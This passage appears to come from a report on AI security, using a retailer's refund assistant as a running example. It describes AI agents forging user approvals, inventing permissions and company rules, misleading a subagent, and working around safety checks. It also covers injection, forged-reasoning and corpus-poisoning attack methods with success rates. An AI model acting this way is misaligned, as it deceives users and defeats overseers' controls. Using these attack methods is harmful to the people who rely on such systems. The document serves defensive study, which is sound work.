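For a token with hidden state *h*, the probe calculates

P(user | h) = exp(w_user · h + b_user) ÷ Σ exp(w_role · h + b_role)

The researchers fit a separate list of weights *w* and constant *b* for each role to the training passages. The dot stands for the inner product, and the sum runs over all the roles. The result is the token's Userness, the probability the probe assigns to the token being user text. Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for tool and system text, and a passage's score is the average over its tokens.

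Ye and colleagues also tested the probes on real conversations, which were not in the training data. In a chat about growing tomatoes, the user's words averaged 74% Userness with the correct tags in place and 75% with every tag removed. Because a probe that had learned only to detect tags still responded to text without any, they concluded that the model represents "tagged as user text" and "sounds like user text" in much the same way.

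Next they put the wording and the tags in conflict. They wrapped each of 200 real conversations entirely in tool tags, which resembles an agent reading a web page that contains a user-style command. If the tags determined how the model read the text, the Userness of the users' words should have dropped almost to zero.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
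|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in all four models. This is strong evidence of what Ye and colleagues call role confusion, in which a model internally treats text as coming from a different role than its tag indicates. But Userness is the probe's estimate, and a high value doesn't prove that the model has lost the information in the tag. Ye and colleagues say in a footnote that wording and tags share a representation only "up to overlapping linear projections", so the hidden states may still hold a usable record of the true tag that this probe doesn't detect.

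For system text, position matters more than wording. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe classified untagged text at the start of the context as system text, while a correctly tagged system message that began 100 tokens in had only about 5% Systemness. This may help explain the failures in *Control Illusion*. Ye and colleagues ran 160 of its prompts and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when the user's instruction would override the system's. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

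### From misreading to obedience

Role confusion matters for security only if it changes what a model does. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly, to summarise a web page containing a command to send a file of simulated passwords to an outside server. They kept the command's wording fixed and wrote 212 templates for the text around it, many of which claimed that the command came from a particular source. They measured the Userness of the command alone.

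Only 24% of the templates attributed the command to the user, but these templates made up the entire top 5% for Userness. Falsely stating in ordinary text that the command came from the user was enough to move the command's hidden states towards those that a real user tag produces.

Ye and colleagues then made 1,000 attempts with randomly drawn templates and pages. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that claim to speak for the user might be better attacks for reasons unrelated to Userness, so the researchers also ran a regression that controlled for the claimed source. With that control, an extra 10 percentage points of Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. Separate experiments with text that imitated a model's own reasoning also linked role confusion to successful attacks.

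All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to mislead. In another test, ordinary injections on 100 web pages succeeded 26% of the time against it and no more than 2% of the time against five other models. One of those five was gpt-oss-120b, which had shown 85% Userness for user-style text under tool tags. So a model can be prone to role confusion and still rarely obey an injection.

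Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, meaning that a model may refuse because it has seen similar attacks in training, even if it misreads the source of this one. They cite work in which skilled human attackers got past models that had scored nearly perfectly on standard tests, as one would expect if the defence covered only familiar attacks. They may well be right, but a warning may also have helped. In the transcript the paper prints from this test, the user tells the agent to watch out for malicious commands in the page.

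### Mistaking the source or ignoring it

Other experiments suggest that models sometimes detect a conflict or a danger and proceed anyway. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions like those in *Control Illusion* and calculated how much each contributed to the first token of the reply. In about 26% of the conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed that token in opposite directions, but the system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases. When Zeng put both instructions in the user's message and presented one as the majority view, that instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of cases.

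Zeng interprets this as a conflict that the model detects but doesn't resolve in the system's favour. The result shows that a claim of popular support influenced this model more than a system tag did. But two contradictory instructions could have opposing effects whoever wrote them, so the result doesn't show that the model identified which one came from the system.

There is better evidence in an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe. Dong and colleagues studied 634 steps at which an agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of them the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. It is hard to put these cases down to a simple mistake about who was speaking. (The 47% isn't an attack success rate, because failing to defend itself doesn't always mean that the model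 carried out the injected order.)

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, also adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless prompts and measured Systemness instead of Userness. The probes distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. This supports a connection between role confusion and obedience in models that Ye and colleagues hadn't tested. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the original task distinguished successful attacks better than the probes did, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.89.

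A detector that checked whether an injection was present showed the reverse pattern. On Qwen, its AUC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. We would expect this from memorisation, because a model that has learned what attacks look like should resist the obvious ones. But clumsy attacks may simply be easier to detect and less likely to work.

These probe results are mostly correlations. A more direct test would be to shift the hidden states along the probe's direction without changing the text, and check whether the model became more or less obedient. Owain Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, tried this on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. He found the same general trends as the paper's main findings but couldn't establish the cause. Shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction barely changed behaviour,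 but neither did shifting them along a direction he had built specifically to change compliance, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Replacing whole stretches of hidden states did change behaviour, but so did random changes of the same size.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction measures role confusion and was never meant to be the cause of obedience. The causal argument rests on the agent test. The command was the same every time, and the researchers measured Userness before the model replied, so a successful attack can't have caused the high Userness. A third factor could still have both raised Userness and made the attack succeed. The author argued that any such factor would have to respond to real tags, respond to false claims about the source, and make the model comply, and that anything with all three properties would be role perception or part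 of it.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Besides changing who seems to be speaking, a template may set the command apart from the rest of the page, so that the model gives it more attention. A regression that controls only for the claimed source wouldn't remove that effect. "A component of role perception" is also a broad description. Models learn from user tags both that a reply is expected and that the writer has some authority, and Userness could mainly measure the expectation of a reply.

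Even a successful intervention could have more than one explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts can partially compensate. The change they observe therefore reflects both the part they disabled and how the rest of the network responded.

The evidence best fits both explanations being true, in proportions that vary between models. Role confusion probably makes obedience more likely in gpt-oss-20b, while Qwen3-8B often recognised a risk but didn't act on it. Nobody has shown how much each explanation contributes in the leading commercial models. Ye and colleagues probed only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the hidden state captures. Their experiments also used text that somebody had written, so they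 don't establish that the same confusion leads a model to act on an instruction it made up itself.

The retailer would need a different fix in each case. If the assistant misidentifies the reviewer's instruction as the customer's request, a clearer internal signal of where each passage came from should help. If it correctly identifies the source but issues the refund anyway, a clearer signal will do little unless the model also learns to act on it.

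## When a model invents an instruction, a permission or a rule

Suppose the customer asks for her £120 back, and nobody has planted an instruction in the retailer's reviews. The assistant pays the refund and records that a manager approved it. No manager did, so the model must have invented the approval.

Models in real products have also written messages and treated them as the user's, claimed more permission than the user gave, and quoted company rules that didn't exist. The evidence is thinner than it is for prompt injection and consists mainly of users' reports, one developer's monitoring of its own model, a tribunal decision and a small experiment.

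### Messages the user never sent

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking it to preview a draft article and list the five worst errors. It found five typos. Then a message that Dwyer hadn't written appeared, saying that the typos were intentional and telling Claude Code to deploy the article. Claude Code published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied that he had written the message.

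In his other case, Dwyer had asked for cheap flights. Claude Code couldn't check some of the routes and asked whether to try again. The reply, which again wasn't from Dwyer, said thanks, that was enough, and he would look up the Paris route himself. Neither incident did lasting harm, but Dwyer had turned off the permission prompts, so Claude Code could follow the invented order and publish without his approval.

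In April, Dwyer collected other people's cases in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). A Reddit user showed Claude writing the instruction "tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip for AI work) and then insisting that the user had written it. The programmer nathell shared a session in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress (record it in the project's history) and then treated its own words as approval.

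*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on LessWrong, reports the same behaviour when Claude Code was monitoring the training of other models on its own. Between checks, it wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:". Some asked it to change how it monitored the training, and it did. The post reports this behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A commenter added a case from late March. Claude Code had asked whether to commit some work and update a notes file. After a notice that a background task had finished, the next message approved both steps and chose a new default setting for the project. Claude Code had started reading a file when the user interrupted to say that he hadn't typed that message. Claude Code agreed and said it had changed nothing.

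We can't estimate from these reports how often this happens. Dwyer suspects that people notice only when the invented message gives permission for something bad. That possibility also makes it hard to judge another commenter's worry that a model could use an invented message to excuse cheating. If the message says that skipping a test is fine, the model can skip it without going against what it takes to be the user's wishes. The reported messages tend to be convenient for the model, but that would also be true if most invented messages were pointless and people didn't report them.

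### What a raw transcript would show

Dwyer first thought the software around the model was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. There are at least two other explanations. The model may write a turn as if it were the user and then continue from it, or it may write a sentence as itself and later misread it as the user's.

Screenshots can't settle this because they show only how the interface displayed the text. A raw transcript would be more useful because it contains the exact tokens that went into and came out of the model, including the role tags.

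| Explanation | Where the invented words first appear | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The software mislabels text | In the model's input under a user tag, although the user typed nothing. The same words may appear earlier as reasoning, a notice or another agent's message. | The model responds as it would to any user. |
| The model writes a user-like turn | In the model's output, perhaps after a typed label such as "Human:". | The model continues with a reply or a tool call. |
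| The model misreads its own words | In the model's output, correctly tagged, with nothing to suggest that a user wrote them. | A later output attributes them to the user. |

If the software mislabelled the text, the model did what it was trained to do. The other two explanations can both apply to the same incident, since a model may write a user-like turn and then mistake it for a real one. Software usually stops the model when it produces a special end-of-turn token, then waits for the person to reply. The word "Human:" is ordinary text, so it doesn't necessarily stop the model.

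Asking the model afterwards what happened is less reliable than reading a transcript, because its answer is also generated text and it may lack the relevant history. Anthropic has described a separate Claude Code bug that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from later requests, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices.

Software does sometimes mislabel text. Anthropic lists a bug, now fixed, in which people typed messages while viewing a subagent (a second copy of the model working on part of a job) and Claude Code attributed them to the main agent. This is the reverse of Dwyer's problem, because the software credited a person's words to the model.

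The best-documented case comes from Cursor, another company's code editor, which can run the same Claude models. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report from May 2026, a customer using Opus 4.7 described several messages he hadn't sent. After the agent offered him a list of options, one of these messages gave option B as the answer, and the agent proceeded as though he had chosen it.

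Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The software sent the model notices that its last reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the reply was complete. The model also repeated the tags that Cursor puts around a user's text, and the software didn't stop these copies from looking like a real message. Together the faults created a loop that used up part of the customer's usage allowance. So the software can mislabel text and the model can write text that looks like a user's in the same session. Staff later said that newer versions had made the false interruption notices much less common, but that they were still tracking the false user messages.

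In an update to his April article, Dwyer notes that several readers doubted his diagnosis because people had seen similar behaviour with other software and other models, including on ChatGPT's website. It also seemed to happen more as a conversation neared the limit of what the model could read. The wording of his own examples also suggests that the software hadn't mislabelled the model's reasoning. The invented messages thank the assistant, make small talk and mention what Dwyer will do himself, and a model's reasoning doesn't usually sound like that. It is more likely that the model wrote the user's side of the conversation in his two cases, though his screenshots can't prove it.

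A later change to Claude Code fits this view. According to Anthropic's release notes, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that the model won't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The approval in the March case came straight after such a notice. A model that has asked a question usually reads the answer next, so a notice arriving instead may prompt it to write the missing answer itself. This explanation is an inference, since the release notes don't cover the mechanism or how well the change works.

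### How far role confusion explains it

Role confusion may explain the second half of this failure. Using role probes, Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds. A model may therefore treat "please deploy" as a user's order even when the model wrote it.

It doesn't explain why the model wrote the order. Pretraining teaches a model to continue any kind of text, including both sides of a conversation, and later training teaches it to write only the assistant's side. Something must weaken that habit. Long conversations and background notices seem the most likely causes, but the evidence for both comes from anecdotes and a release note.

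The strongest support for the idea comes from the reverse case, in which an attacker forges the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues had a second model write false reasoning in the style of the target model, then put it in a user's message with a harmful request. They tested the attack with 313 requests and six OpenAI models. Ordinary attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the forged reasoning succeeded about 60% on average. It worked nearly as well when the argument was absurd. When the researchers rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the typical style of a model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

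So the style of a text can change what a model does as well as what a probe detects. But in that attack, the models treated someone else's words as their own reasoning. Claude Code apparently made the reverse error and treated its own words as someone else's. The word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues found errors of this second kind, but it never required the models to act on them.

Another, simpler explanation for the obedience is that the model is continuing its own output. Ye and colleagues point out that an assistant tag marks text as the model's own, to be trusted and continued. A model that has written "yes, deploy it" might deploy because that action follows from the text so far, even if it isn't confused about who wrote the words.

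To separate the two explanations, researchers could place an invented order in an open model's own turn, correctly tagged, in two versions with the same meaning. One version would sound like a user and the other like an assistant announcing a decision. If role confusion causes the obedience, the first version should have higher Userness and lead to the action more often. If the model is following its own text, both versions should lead to the action about equally often. Without such a result, role confusion remains a reasonable hypothesis about the invented messages. It fits Dwyer's first case best, because Claude said afterwards that Dwyer had written the message, but that reply could also have been an ordinary hallucination about the conversation.

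### Permission that the user didn't give

A model may claim more permission than its user gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, contains several examples. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved customers. Anthropic found the examples by monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1.

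In one of them, a user asked Fable 5.1 to post a review of some proposed code by writing only "post". The model passed the job to a subagent, which refused to act without an order from the user himself. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message in the user's name. The message falsely stated that he had written the review and its comments himself, and it told the subagent not to ask for confirmation again. An automatic check blocked the command.

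The model's written reasoning makes this case unusual. The model wrote that the first subagent had refused because a message from another agent isn't consent, and that the second subagent might treat the first message it received as the user's instruction. So the model doesn't seem to have confused who said what, since its reasoning identified the real source and its message then hid that source from the second subagent. Any role confusion would have been the second subagent's.

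In another example, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation in which the user asked it to bypass the limit on deletions. He had never written those words. He had apparently sent some kind of approval after the model mentioned deleting a job, so the model may have had a real permission and invented the wording, or it may have stretched the permission to cover more than he meant. Either way, the check was useless as a safeguard, because it accepted the model's own account of what the user had said. (Software can avoid this by comparing the claim with a log of the user's actual messages.)

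Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions to reach some version of the user's goal in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure covers every kind of circumvention that the monitoring found, including attempts to get around broken security checks. Anthropic gives the same ceiling for a narrower group of cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, but only some of those involved overstating what the user wanted. The card gives no separate figure for overstated permission.

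The rate is per completion, a single stretch of output, and a long job can involve hundreds of them. If incidents occurred independently in exactly 0.01% of completions, about 2% of jobs with 200 completions would include at least one. The true figure could be far lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit. But most completions probably never run into a restriction, so the rate among those that do must be higher than the overall rate. The data come from Anthropic's own traffic, which mixes real work with test runs, and the count includes only what an automated system detected.

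The same monitoring caught Fable 5.1 inventing a message with no obvious purpose. Someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It attributed the message "well done Claude!" to a user whose name it had made up, and reset the count. Anthropic puts this among harmless but erratic behaviours, which it saw in less than 0.001% of completions. In a real alarm system, though, resetting the count could hide that nobody was responding.

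Anthropic also tested for what it calls input hallucination: inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. In about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios, one model simulated situations with Mythos 5.1 and another judged the results. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model hallucinates inputs, because the judge scored nearly every session on every kind of behaviour, including many sessions where the behaviour was unlikely to come up.

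The same tests found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, and was slightly more willing to bypass a required approval. Yet it was better at reporting what its inputs contained. If poor tracking of sources caused all the problems, we might expect them to improve together. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the models' training differed in many ways, but it is a reason to doubt that a single remedy would fix all of these problems.

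Anthropic acknowledges that these tests have limited coverage of long jobs and jobs shared by several agents. Fable 5.1 misled its subagent under those conditions, so the improvement in input hallucination may not extend to them. Anthropic also thinks Fable 5.1 may distort the user's intent slightly more often than earlier models when it instructs subagents, though changes to the company's own safeguards and instructions could explain the difference.

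A permission can also expand when software shortens the record of a conversation. Many agents replace the earlier part of the record with a model-written summary when it nears the limit of what a model can read. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines how this affects software that decides whether the user has authorized an action. In its example, a customer asks a banking agent how much she spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an order to pay an attacker. The authorization software refuses the payment because nothing in her question permits it. After the summary replaces the original messages, the software treats a model's account of what she said as her own words. A mistake in the summary can then lead the software to authorize something she never asked for, even if the agent makes no error.

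Models can also invent an attack. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber describes a session in which Claude reported finding a prompt injection, said it hadn't obeyed it, and asked what to do next. The user chose to investigate, and later asked whether the injection was real. Claude said it had made the injection up and that a search of the relevant files had found nothing. This is one user's account, and it relies partly on the model's admission. But it shows a fabricated instruction misleading a person even though the model had refused to follow it. A retailer that counts the injections its assistant reports could overestimate the number of attacks.

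### Rules that nobody made

An assistant that talks to customers can also invent the company's rules. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the site with the airline's policy, which did not allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

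Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, but the tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, since he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a large language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Even so, the retailer should expect that a customer may try to hold it to a refund rule that its assistant made up.

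Cursor had a similar problem in April 2025. Some customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one asked why, an AI support agent called Sam replied that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. Customers complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and several said they had cancelled. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, explained that customers could use several machines, and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

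Both systems hallucinated a policy but took no action based on it. The consequences came from how people responded, when Moffatt bought a ticket and Cursor's customers cancelled their subscriptions. If the retailer's assistant invented a 45-day refund period and could pay refunds, it could act on that rule before anyone else read it.

Neither case shows why the system invented the rule. It may have filled a gap with something plausible, as models do with other missing facts. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) of J.P. Morgan's AI research group propose another cause. They think that when a system's instructions can't all be satisfied at once, the model invents an outside obstacle, such as a policy limit or a technical fault, and presents it as fact. They call this constraint-evasive fabrication.

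The researchers became interested after testing a banking assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. When a user threatened to end the assistant's connection, it answered three messages in a row with what looked like a software error. It went back to normal when the user offered to continue with a passcode. The researchers say that none of these errors had happened. The model never faked such a complete crash in their later experiments, so that part of their case depends on a single uncontrolled test.

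For the experiments, the researchers built a GPT-4o agent that had to help a customer but couldn't take the necessary step, such as opening a bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then made honest answers harder over nine levels, from 0 to 8. The first few added threats and hints. Level 5 removed the billing data and discouraged the agent from saying it was an AI. Level 7 stopped it from taking back earlier claims and showed it fragments of error messages.

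In 360 turns at levels 0 to 3, the researchers counted no fabrications. The agent instead revealed data it should have protected, admitted it was an AI or sent the customer elsewhere. At level 5 it began to invent explanations, such as a delayed transfer between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned. The main test used eight conversations of 60 turns each, four at level 5 and four at level 7. Fabrications appeared in six of the eight, accounting for 14 of the 240 turns at level 5 (about 6%) and 71 of the 240 at level 7 (about 30%).

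The researchers report 3.8 times as many fabrications at level 7 as at level 5, but they averaged over all four conversations at level 7 and only the three at level 5 that contained fabrications. Averaging over all four at both levels gives a ratio of about five. The count may also be too low for invented instructions, permissions and rules. The researchers report no fabrications at level 4, yet they describe the agent citing "audit restrictions" there that were absent from its instructions. That is an invented rule, though they treat it as a borderline case.

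Rodríguez and colleagues' description of the behaviour as spontaneous is hard to accept in full. Level 2 allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations, and level 3 hinted at the kind of excuse the researchers were looking for. The levels were cumulative, so the agent had already received both when it started inventing faults. By level 7 the researchers had deliberately ruled out every honest answer. The experiment shows that GPT-4o would invent an excuse under heavy pressure and with some encouragement, but not how often an ordinary support assistant would. The researchers also say that their evidence comes from one model and that newer ones may behave differently.

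They also gave the agent the correct billing figures partway through the conversation to see whether it would stop fabricating. It used the figures when it hadn't yet invented anything. After one invented excuse, it acknowledged the figures but kept blaming the system, and in the four trials with two or more earlier excuses, it ignored them. They suggest the agent had become committed to its story. With one trial per condition, the evidence is weak, and the later trials had longer conversations and a more frustrated customer, either of which might explain the result.

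At level 5, agents in four of the five simulated bank departments invented excuses. The compliance department's agent instead said that it wasn't authorised to comment, an honest refusal that its formal manner allowed. The retailer could accidentally rule out an honest refusal by telling its assistant never to discuss internal rules, never to pass a customer to staff and always to resolve the problem. If the refund system then failed, no honest reply would satisfy all three instructions. Letting the assistant say that it can't process the refund, without giving a reason, would remove the conflict.

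## How planted passages become false answers

An assistant can state a false rule without inventing it, by accurately reporting a passage that somebody planted. Suppose somebody posts a review on the retailer's site claiming that the shop now gives refunds for 90 days. When the coat customer asks for her money back on day 41, the search retrieves the review, and the assistant tells her that she qualifies.

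### Two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set two conditions for this kind of corpus poisoning. The search must include the planted passage among the few it passes to the model, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The chance of a false answer is roughly the product of the two:

P(false answer) = P(passage retrieved) × P(model adopts its claim | passage retrieved)

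If the search retrieves the review for 90% of refund questions, and the assistant repeats the review's false claim in 80% of those cases, customers get the false answer to 72% of refund questions (0.9 × 0.8). Halving either rate halves the result to 36%, so the retailer can reduce the risk by improving its search or by changing how the model handles retrieved text.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public datasets, choosing a wrong answer to each question. They added five texts per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. In the harder version, the attacker couldn't see the collection or query either the search system or the model. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

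The researchers also tried other kinds of planted text. These are the results on Natural Questions, where the search returned five passages each time:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but asserts no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Asserts the wrong answer, with nothing added to help retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Orders the model to give the wrong answer | 73% | 62% |
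| Designed to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The first row shows that getting a planted passage retrieved doesn't help the attacker unless the passage contains a claim for the model to adopt. In the second row, the attack succeeded more often than one might expect from the share of planted passages, because a model may adopt a false claim even when some of the other passages are genuine.

The attack reached 97% under conditions very favourable to the attacker. With five planted texts and five passages retrieved, the model read almost nothing except false passages, so it rarely had to choose between conflicting evidence. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages, only about a tenth of them planted, the attack still worked 41% of the time in one test. It also worked less often against agents that ran their own searches, succeeding 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three datasets. Rewording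 each question before the search reduced the success rates only to 87%, 93% and 79%.

### With only one planted passage

A stranger might plant one review but not five that all match the same question, so later studies have allowed the attacker fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG's method with one document on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and it succeeded on 58% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% for that model with five documents, though other differences between the two experiments may explain part of the drop.

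Chang and colleagues focused on the first condition, which they thought earlier work on indirect prompt injection had mostly taken for granted. Many of those experiments put the malicious text straight into the context or had the user ask for the document that contained it. The researchers instead planted a single text, an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything, in each of 11 collections and asked ordinary questions. Without changes to help retrieval, the text never ranked among the top five passages.

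The researchers then optimised the text for each question, using only the embeddings that a commercial service would return. The search now retrieved it almost every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. The optimisation cost as little as $0.21 per question. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer.

The size of the collection made no clear difference to the attack's success, but competition from genuine passages did. To reach the top five, a planted text must match the question better than the fifth-best genuine passage does. On MS MARCO, the similarity between that genuine passage and the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 when it failed. A planted review about ordinary refunds would face strong competition from the retailer's several pages on that subject, but one about clearance goods would compete with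 only one page and could easily outrank it. When the genuine documents barely cover a question, the model is more likely to guess and a planted passage is more likely to be retrieved.

This attack still requires the attacker to predict the question and to know, or guess, which embedding model the application uses. A system using OpenAI's embeddings retrieved text optimised for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family only 10% of the time. Text optimised for OpenAI's embeddings transferred better, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret would help the retailer somewhat, but not reliably.

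*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets the second condition with a single planted document that presents the wrong answer as an update to something that used to be true. Across three datasets and four small open models, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, matching or beating the best rival method in every combination of dataset and model. Shops do change their refund rules, so a claimed update to them is plausible.

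These figures probably overstate the danger in a large collection. Lu and colleagues searched only samples of the datasets, with 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. The largest sample had the lowest success rates, 61% to 63%. A small shop's collection is closer in size to these samples than to millions of Wikipedia passages, but it also contains plenty of unrelated material, whereas the researchers kept only passages relevant to their test questions.

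Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* that search systems for medical questions were also vulnerable across 225 combinations of document collection, search method, question and planted information.

### Claims, orders and both together

An attacker can plant either a claim, such as that the refund period is 90 days, or an instruction to tell customers that they have 90 days. Both can produce the same reply, but they have different strengths.

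A planted claim is usually easier to get retrieved than a planted order because it is already about the right subject. In PoisonedRAG, false claims with nothing added to help retrieval still made up 48% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions and 99% on HotpotQA. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the order to answer "Yes", which had nothing to do with the questions, was never retrieved. Retrieval also seems to explain much of the difference between claims and orders in PoisonedRAG's results. On HotpotQA, where the search found both kinds almost every time, orders succeeded 93% of the time and claims 99%.

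Planted claims are also harder to detect than planted instructions. Software can look for text that addresses the model or tells it what to do, and Zou and colleagues cite work in which such detectors caught most injected instructions with few false alarms. A false sentence about refund periods contains no instruction, so someone would have to know the real policy to recognise it as false.

A planted order can lead to actions as well as answers. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, a user asked an ordinary question about frequently discussed emails, and a single planted email led agents built on GPT-4o to send secret login keys to an outsider in about 80% of trials.

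*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined planted passages with prompt injection. The attacker planted five passages supporting a wrong answer to one chosen question, and added an instruction to whatever the user asked, so that the model would answer the chosen question instead. A compromised browser plug-in, or other software that handles the question on its way to the model, could add this instruction. Across eight models and three datasets, the system gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average, compared with 92% under PoisonedRAG.

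Planted passages about one subject are useless if the user asks about another, but the added order changes what the search looks for, so the passages come up anyway. It also changes the model's task. The order can do both without planted passages, but nothing then leads the model to give the attacker's particular wrong answer. In one test without planted passages, the order moved Llama 3.1 8B towards the attacker's subject on 90% of Natural Questions, but moved Qwen2.5 7B on only 2%. The test counted moving to that subject as success even if the model didn't give the wrong answer.

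The attacker no longer has to predict the user's question, which matters more than the gain of 6 percentage points. But the attacker needs access to both the document collection and the user's messages, which is a lot to assume. The two averages also aren't quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues used one fixed wrong answer per dataset for their own attack, while PoisonedRAG had to produce a different one for each question. An unusually easy wrong answer could have raised the 98%.

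The attack also had limits. On MS MARCO, it succeeded only about 30% of the time with one planted passage and needed five to exceed 90%. With Qwen2.5 7B on the same dataset, the success rate fell from 97% to 82% when the search returned ten passages instead of five. Some cautious models refused to answer or ignored the planted instruction even when the passages reached them.

Wang and colleagues put the order in the user's question, so they didn't test what happens when a claim and an order both arrive in retrieved documents. The two could reinforce each other. If a review contains an order to refund the coat, the returns page gives the assistant a reason to refuse, because 41 days is past the limit. If another review contains the claim that the limit is now 90 days, the same refund appears to follow the shop's rules.

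### Answers that are vague instead of wrong

A planted passage can also do harm without making the model give a false answer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied what they call soft failures, in which the model writes a fluent, on-topic reply that doesn't answer the question. In their example, when a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the affected system discusses the song, mentions conflicting accounts that don't exist, and never commits to an answer.

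The researchers planted one document per question and used only questions that the system had answered well before the attack. They also added an extra place to the search results so that the planted document didn't push out a genuine one. GPT-4.1 mini scored how informative each reply was. On three older open models, 80% to 98% of replies became vague, while no more than about 15% became outright refusals. Retrieving ten passages didn't weaken the attack, even though the genuine ones then greatly outnumbered the planted one.

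Documents optimised to affect Llama 2 7B also made commercial models give vague replies, 67% of the time with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These were small, fast models even when they were current, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 mini's scores to improve the documents during the attack, which could have inflated the final scores. They report that human raters and other scoring models supported the results.

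Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to safety training, which teaches models to hedge when sources seem to disagree. A document that makes the sources seem to disagree can make a model hedge even when the genuine passages are clear.

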